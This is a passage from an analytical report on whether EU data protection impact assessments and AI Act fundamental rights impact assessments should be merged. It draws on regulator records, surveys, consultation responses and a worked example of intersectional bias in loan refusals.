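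Because the FRIA form is compulsory, a deployer cannot send the market surveillance authority a combined document of its own design or the file that APDCAT's software exports. It will have to transfer the relevant parts into the official form. According to the European Commission, the AI Office drafted the form with input from the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights and will also offer it as an online tool.

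The amended Article 27(5), as it appears on euaiact.com, lets the bank reuse its DPIA in the form by either referring to sections of it or copying them. If the bank refers to sections, the financial supervisor cannot fully understand the form without the DPIA, which Article 27 does not expressly require the bank to attach. If the bank copies them, the form makes sense by itself, but the bank has to keep two versions of the same text up to date. Copying is probably better for the short descriptive parts. For risks, the bank should write new text anyway, because the DPIA's risk section may cover only data subjects.

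The Commission's form is the only one of these tools with a planned trial by outside organisations. The AI Office asked deployers to volunteer by 4 December 2026 to try the draft on one of their own systems. If many did, it will select a mix of sectors, sizes and countries. Most volunteers will presumably already have a DPIA for the system they choose. If the AI Office records how much of the DPIA they reuse and what they have to add, it will produce the first real measurement of how much the two assessments overlap. It could learn more by giving some volunteers a combined form and comparing the harms each group finds.

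### Canada, the Netherlands and the ISO standards

Public bodies in Canada and the Netherlands have used AI impact assessments for longer, and both countries kept the privacy assessment separate.

Canada's federal departments must complete an Algorithmic Impact Assessment before they use an automated system to make or support administrative decisions. This online questionnaire scores the system's risks and safeguards and places it at one of four impact levels. Higher levels bring stricter duties, such as more human involvement in decisions. The privacy impact assessment remains a separate document, but the questionnaire includes a question on whether the department has completed or updated one. The AI assessment therefore serves partly to check that the privacy assessment exists.

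In the Canadian total, a grave risk to one right can be hidden by low scores elsewhere, a weakness that Mantelero's method avoids. The Canadian government needs a single level because it attaches duties to the result. Article 27 has no such levels, so a European deployer gains little from a total score.

The Dutch government's Fundamental Rights and Algorithms Impact Assessment (FRAIA) is closer to a merger. Pandit and Rintamäki describe it as adapting the DPIA process into a broader assessment of rights, although it predates the AI Act. A team discusses why it wants an algorithm, what data and methods it will use, and how staff will act on the output. For each right at stake, the team then considers how serious the interference is and whether it is necessary and proportionate. This fills the largest gap in Article 27 of the AI Act by extending the DPIA's most demanding test to rights other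 than privacy. The FRAIA does not replace the DPIA, which Dutch public bodies must still complete when the GDPR requires it.

The FRAIA is easy to confuse with another Dutch tool, the AI Impact Assessment (AIIA). *L’avaluació d’impacte en els drets fonamentals de l’ús d’intel·ligència artificial* (Simón Castellano, 2025) examines the AIIA alongside the Catalan model.

International standards also coordinate the assessments rather than replace one with another. ISO/IEC 42005:2025 gives guidance on AI impact assessments and includes an annex on aligning them with other assessments. Privacy impact assessments have their own standard, ISO/IEC 29134. A company could follow both voluntary standards with one team and one set of facts, but in the EU it would still have to comply with Article 35 and, if Article 27 applies, fill in the Commission's form.

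## What practice and testimony show

Even with a good form, the quality of an assessment depends much on how organisations carry it out and who does the work. FRIAs are not compulsory yet, so most of the evidence concerns DPIAs. It gives some indication of whether DPIAs cover the harms AI causes, but not of whether a merged assessment would do better than two separate ones.

### What Ireland's regulator has seen

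Many of the world's largest technology companies have their European headquarters in Ireland, which makes its Data Protection Commission (DPC) their lead privacy regulator in the EU. The DPC's *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Innovation* (2026) covers its supervision of AI from 2021 to 2025. This supervision is voluntary, separate from formal inquiries, and meant to find serious risks before a company launches a product in Europe.

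The Data Protection Commission (DPC, 2026) reports that its engagements covered about 180 AI products and services, including language models, facial recognition and age checks. Its staff reviewed thousands of pages of risk assessments and other documents, and most engagements ended in recommendations. The DPC says this work improved compliance on legal bases, transparency, data minimisation and the protection of children.

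Transparency was a particularly common problem, coming up in 72% of the supervision staff's decisions, according to *Ireland's DPC reports a 'significant' increase in AI-related engagements* (Woollacott, 2026). Some companies thought they had good reasons for saying little, such as the risk that fraudsters could evade a detection system once they knew how it worked. The DPC told companies that explaining the processing afterwards does not make up for failing to inform people beforehand.

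Discrimination is much less prominent in the review. The DPC's observations on AI have six headings: transparency, legal basis, the right to object, data minimisation, children and automated decisions. Legal bases take up about seven pages and automated decisions about one. The glossary defines a DPIA as an assessment of the impact on "the protection of personal data". Article 35(1) uses the same phrase, but a company that considers only that phrase could overlook the wider "rights and freedoms" elsewhere in the article.

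These are natural priorities for a privacy regulator, and they don't prove that the companies' DPIAs ignored discrimination. But companies learn what to write from the questions regulators ask. If only a data protection authority reads a merged assessment, companies will probably put most of their effort into the privacy sections.

The Irish record also provides little evidence about the systems that need a FRIA. Linkomies, in *Ireland DPC prioritises AI and prepares to issue a report*, reports from a May 2026 conference that AI accounts for a quarter of the DPC's engagement with controllers, and generative AI for 79% of that. A chatbot for the general public raises different problems from a model that ranks benefit claims. Companies that discuss a product with their regulator before launch may also write better DPIAs than most.

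Individual cases give a mixed picture:

- The DPC reviewed OpenAI's DPIA before the EU launch of ChatGPT Agent, according to McCann FitzGerald's *DPC Annual Report 2025*. It also made Meta and LinkedIn improve transparency and protections for under-18s when they trained AI on users' data, but has not found either company's processing compliant.
- The UK's regulator, the ICO, decided in June 2024 that Snap had met its DPIA duties for My AI, a chatbot based on ChatGPT. The law firm DAC Beachcroft recommends the decision to practitioners for its detail on what a DPIA should contain.
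- FC Barcelona rated 14 of the 17 risks in a DPIA as low and still drew a fine under Article 35, as reported by Rijo (2026), in *DPIA*.

The Snap decision suggests that an ordinary DPIA can satisfy a regulator even for a new kind of AI product. The Barcelona case is a warning about any assessment, merged or separate, in which organisations grade their own risks.

### Privacy teams already do much of the work

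The practical case for integration starts with staffing. The IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, surveyed more than 670 people in 45 countries and territories in spring 2024. *AI Governance Profession Report 2025* (Sentinella, Fuelle and colleagues, 2025) found that the privacy team had primary responsibility for AI governance in 22% of organisations. Legal and compliance teams led equally often, and IT teams led in 17%. Fifty-seven percent of respondents said their privacy team had or would have additional AI governance duties.

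Sentinella and colleagues describe a common way of merging the two assessments, in which organisations add questions about AI to their existing privacy assessments. This has clear advantages over setting up a separate AI team, which would have to start from scratch. The privacy team already knows which data a system uses, has a procedure for approving new projects, and can stop a project that is not ready.

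When the privacy team led, 67% of respondents were also confident of complying with the AI Act, against 52% overall. This is weak evidence for merging, because the survey measured confidence rather than performance, more than three years before the FRIA duty applies. Organisations with strong privacy teams may also simply be larger or better funded, and a privacy association's survey probably reaches more organisations that take privacy seriously.

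The best objection to relying on existing staff is that they may lack both the time and the knowledge. In the same IAPP survey, 49% of respondents said that poor understanding of AI was an obstacle to AI governance. Sentinella and colleagues themselves conclude that AI's distinctive risks require several departments to work together. *Privacy Governance Report 2024* (Kanthasamy, Saniuk-Heinig and Fischer, 2024) found that more than 80% of privacy professionals already had duties beyond privacy. ISACA, an association for IT governance professionals, found in its *State of Privacy 2026* survey that the median privacy team had shrunk from eight people to five in a year.

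A team of five could coordinate both of the bank's assessments, but it would need help from people who understand lending and can compare refusal rates between groups. If the bank merges the assessments to avoid paying for that help, it will save money on the part of the FRIA that a DPIA is least likely to cover.

Separate teams have problems too. Navrina Singh, who founded the AI governance company Credo AI, says in the IAPP report that organisations often split the work between privacy, legal, security and risk teams, and that AI impact assessments are inconsistent as a result. Credo AI co-published the report and has a commercial interest in the subject. But 27% of respondents also said their organisation had not integrated AI risk management well into its wider risk management.

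### What banks, researchers and data protection officers want

The EDPB's consultation on its draft DPIA template, which has no field for AI, let organisations say how the two assessments should fit together. Banks made the most detailed request. In the European Banking Federation's *EBF response to the European Data Protection Board's consultation on its Template* (2026), they ask for DPIAs and FRIAs to be integrated as far as possible, in both substance and structure, while each keeps its own legal basis and objectives. They also want to be able to refer to a FRIA in a DPIA instead of repeating it.

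The federation points out that a DPIA does not have to be one document. A bank can keep its security records, retention schedules and risk assessments in different places, as long as it can trace how they fit together. So the banks prefer one process with linked files to a single merged form. With linked files, the credit specialists at the bank in the earlier example could maintain the analysis of refusals while its privacy team maintained the description of the data.

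Linked files make an assessment harder for outsiders to check. A regulator may have to request several documents to follow one argument, and each could change without the others. The federation's condition that the bank can trace the links is therefore essential.

The banks also want to choose their own method for both assessments. They can choose how to do the analysis, but the AI Act requires them to report the FRIA's results on the official form.

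In its response, d.pia.lab (2026), a Brussels research group that studies impact assessments, called for stronger coordination between DPIAs and the assessments under the AI Act. It also asked for guidance on technologies that an organisation uses in several processing activities, which would help a city that runs two AI systems under one DPIA. In their *Response to the Public Consultation of the European Data Protection Board* (2026), data protection officers from six EU bodies, including the European Parliament and the European Medicines Agency, asked for more practical examples.

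| | European Banking Federation | d.pia.lab | Data protection officers of six EU bodies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Link to the FRIA | Integrate as far as possible and allow cross-references | Coordinate more closely | Not mentioned |
| Detail in the DPIA | Fewer compulsory fields, more guidance on method | Clearer criteria for severity, likelihood and less intrusive alternatives | Clearer risk scales, and examples that include AI systems |
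| Views of data subjects | Clarify that not every DPIA needs them | Involve data subjects more systematically | Not mentioned |
| Publication | Clarify that it is voluntary | Encourage it and create public repositories | Allow organisations to publish some parts and withhold others |

The banks and the researchers both want closer links between the assessments, but they disagree about how demanding the result should be. The federation complains that the template has elements of a "tick-the-box approach" and could require hundreds of entries for individual data items. This complaint is reasonable, because a team that spends a week listing data fields has less time to think about who could be harmed.

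Some of the federation's proposed cuts would nevertheless make AI harms easier to miss. It would prefer to delete the section on data quality, where the bank might record that it has little credit history for recent immigrants. The federation also wants to combine the risks of normal operation with those of incidents, and a combined list could easily fill up with security breaches.

The federation also argues that a bank with very many customers finds it difficult to ask data subjects for their views. But the bank could interview a few dozen rejected applicants, or a consumer organisation that advises them, and learn about effects on households that its own records do not show.

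### Harms that a DPIA can miss

The clearest case against relying on the DPIA comes from the debate before the AI Act passed, when some opponents of the FRIA argued that it would duplicate the DPIA. Alex Lawrence-Archer of AWO, a data rights law firm, answered them in a legal opinion hosted by the campaign group Avaaz. *Ensuring consideration of fundamental rights in the EU AI Act* (Lawrence-Archer, 2023) identified three main gaps in the DPIA.

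AI can harm people without using their personal data. A navigation app could send traffic through quiet streets and worsen air quality for residents whose data it never handles. Police could use anonymous crime statistics to send more patrols to neighbourhoods with many ethnic minority residents. A railway could raise peak fares for people who live far from work. A border agency could predict the routes of unsafe boats and fail to send a patrol where one was needed. In the last three cases, Lawrence-Archer saw no need for a data protection impact assessment at all.

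Second, DPIAs might concentrate on security and confidentiality even when the law allows a broader reading. Lawrence-Archer pointed to guidance from France, the Netherlands and Ireland. The examples of risks in the Irish guidance included disclosing data and keeping it too long, but not algorithmic discrimination.

Third, the DPIA rules are weak on transparency and enforcement. Controllers rarely publish DPIAs, and the rules leave it to the regulator to stop a dangerous project. Under the European Parliament's draft of the FRIA, a deployer that could not plan how to mitigate the risks would have had to abandon the system. Most deployers would also have had to involve representatives of the people affected.

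The final Act weakened this case considerably. Article 27 does not include the duty to abandon a system or the duty to involve representatives. Lawrence-Archer's examples still show the limits of a DPIA, but a FRIA would cover few of them. Navigation apps and rail fares are not among the Act's high-risk categories, and the police system is probably outside them too, because the entries on law enforcement mainly concern assessments of individuals. The boat system is harder to classify.

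The argument about security has held up better, but only partly. The French and UK regulators now ask controllers to consider discrimination, though the risk tables in the EDPB's draft template still cover only data subjects. Lawrence-Archer also conceded that nobody could conclusively show what DPIAs leave out, because so few are public. The public repositories that d.pia.lab proposes would help settle this.

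Lawrence-Archer objected to treating a DPIA as sufficient on its own, but not to completing both assessments in one file. The opinion describes the overlap as "readily resolved" by carrying out the two assessments together, as the Parliament's draft required.

### Which rights and groups an assessment considers

Some scholars see a broader role for the DPIA. Lawrence-Archer cites Heleen Janssen, who argued in 2020 that the GDPR already requires controllers to consider fundamental rights, though she acknowledged that they face a lot of uncertainty about how to do so. The EU's data protection authorities said in 2017 that a DPIA mainly concerns privacy but may also involve free speech, free movement and protection from discrimination. On this reading, a thorough DPIA could cover much of what a human rights assessment would cover wherever AI uses personal data.

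The law leaves room for that, but also for a much narrower DPIA. A separate FRIA section removes some of that choice.

Even a full FRIA can leave people out. Lasek-Markey and Hogan (2025), in *Delivering on the Promise of the Fundamental Rights Impact Assessments*, count 23 rights that the AI Act mentions, but argue that AI could affect every substantive right in the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights. A team that used the Act's list as a checklist would therefore start with too few rights. They also recommend intersectionality and vulnerability theory, two ideas that are unusual in EU law. The first is the study of how disadvantages combine, for example for women who are also immigrants. The second treats vulnerability as something anyone can experience, depending on their circumstances and the institutions around them.

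Intersectionality makes a practical difference to the bank. Suppose its model assesses 2,000 applicants who would all repay their loans, and wrongly refuses the following numbers:

| | Women | Men | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recent immigrants | 20 of 100 (20%) | 6 of 100 (6%) | 26 of 200 (13%) |
| Other applicants | 45 of 900 (5%) | 54 of 900 (6%) | 99 of 1,800 (5.5%) |
| Total | 65 of 1,000 (6.5%) | 60 of 1,000 (6%) | 125 of 2,000 (6.25%) |

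The bank's model wrongly refuses one in five creditworthy immigrant women, but this shows up only when the bank looks at sex and immigration status together. Comparing women with men shows almost no difference, while comparing immigrants with everyone else shows a large one but wrongly suggests that immigrant men are affected too. The bank could miss the problem in a DPIA, a FRIA or a merged assessment if the form covered only one characteristic at a time. Percentages are also less reliable for small groups, so the bank should check whether the pattern persists with more applicants.

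This is one reason the choice between one document and two matters less than the questions in them. Mantelero's objection to data protection categories also doesn't rule out a shared file, as long as the file keeps separate ratings and has contributors who understand each right.

### Disputes about format and disputes about the duty

Much of the disagreement about merging is about whether the FRIA should exist and how much it should require. The opponents whom Lawrence-Archer answered in 2023 wanted no FRIA duty because, they argued, other rules already covered the same risks. The European Banking Federation, by contrast, accepted in 2026 that the two assessments would coexist and asked for less repetition.

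Evidence of overlap supports the banks' request much better than it supports abolishing the FRIA. If half of a bank's answers appear in both assessments, the obvious remedy is to write those answers once, but the bank would still need to write the other half. Without the FRIA, the bank would still have a duty not to discriminate, but it might discover a problem only when a rejected applicant sued.

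Other critics, such as the consumer organisation CECU, find the FRIA duty too weak. Lasek-Markey and Hogan also note that it leaves out most private employers. A better template cannot fix this, because employers not covered by the duty have no reason to use it.

The worry that a DPIA will absorb the FRIA hardly applies to those employers, because they have no FRIA. The most useful form of merging available to them is probably to add questions about discrimination, affected groups and human oversight to the DPIA for a recruitment tool, which they can do without a change in the law.
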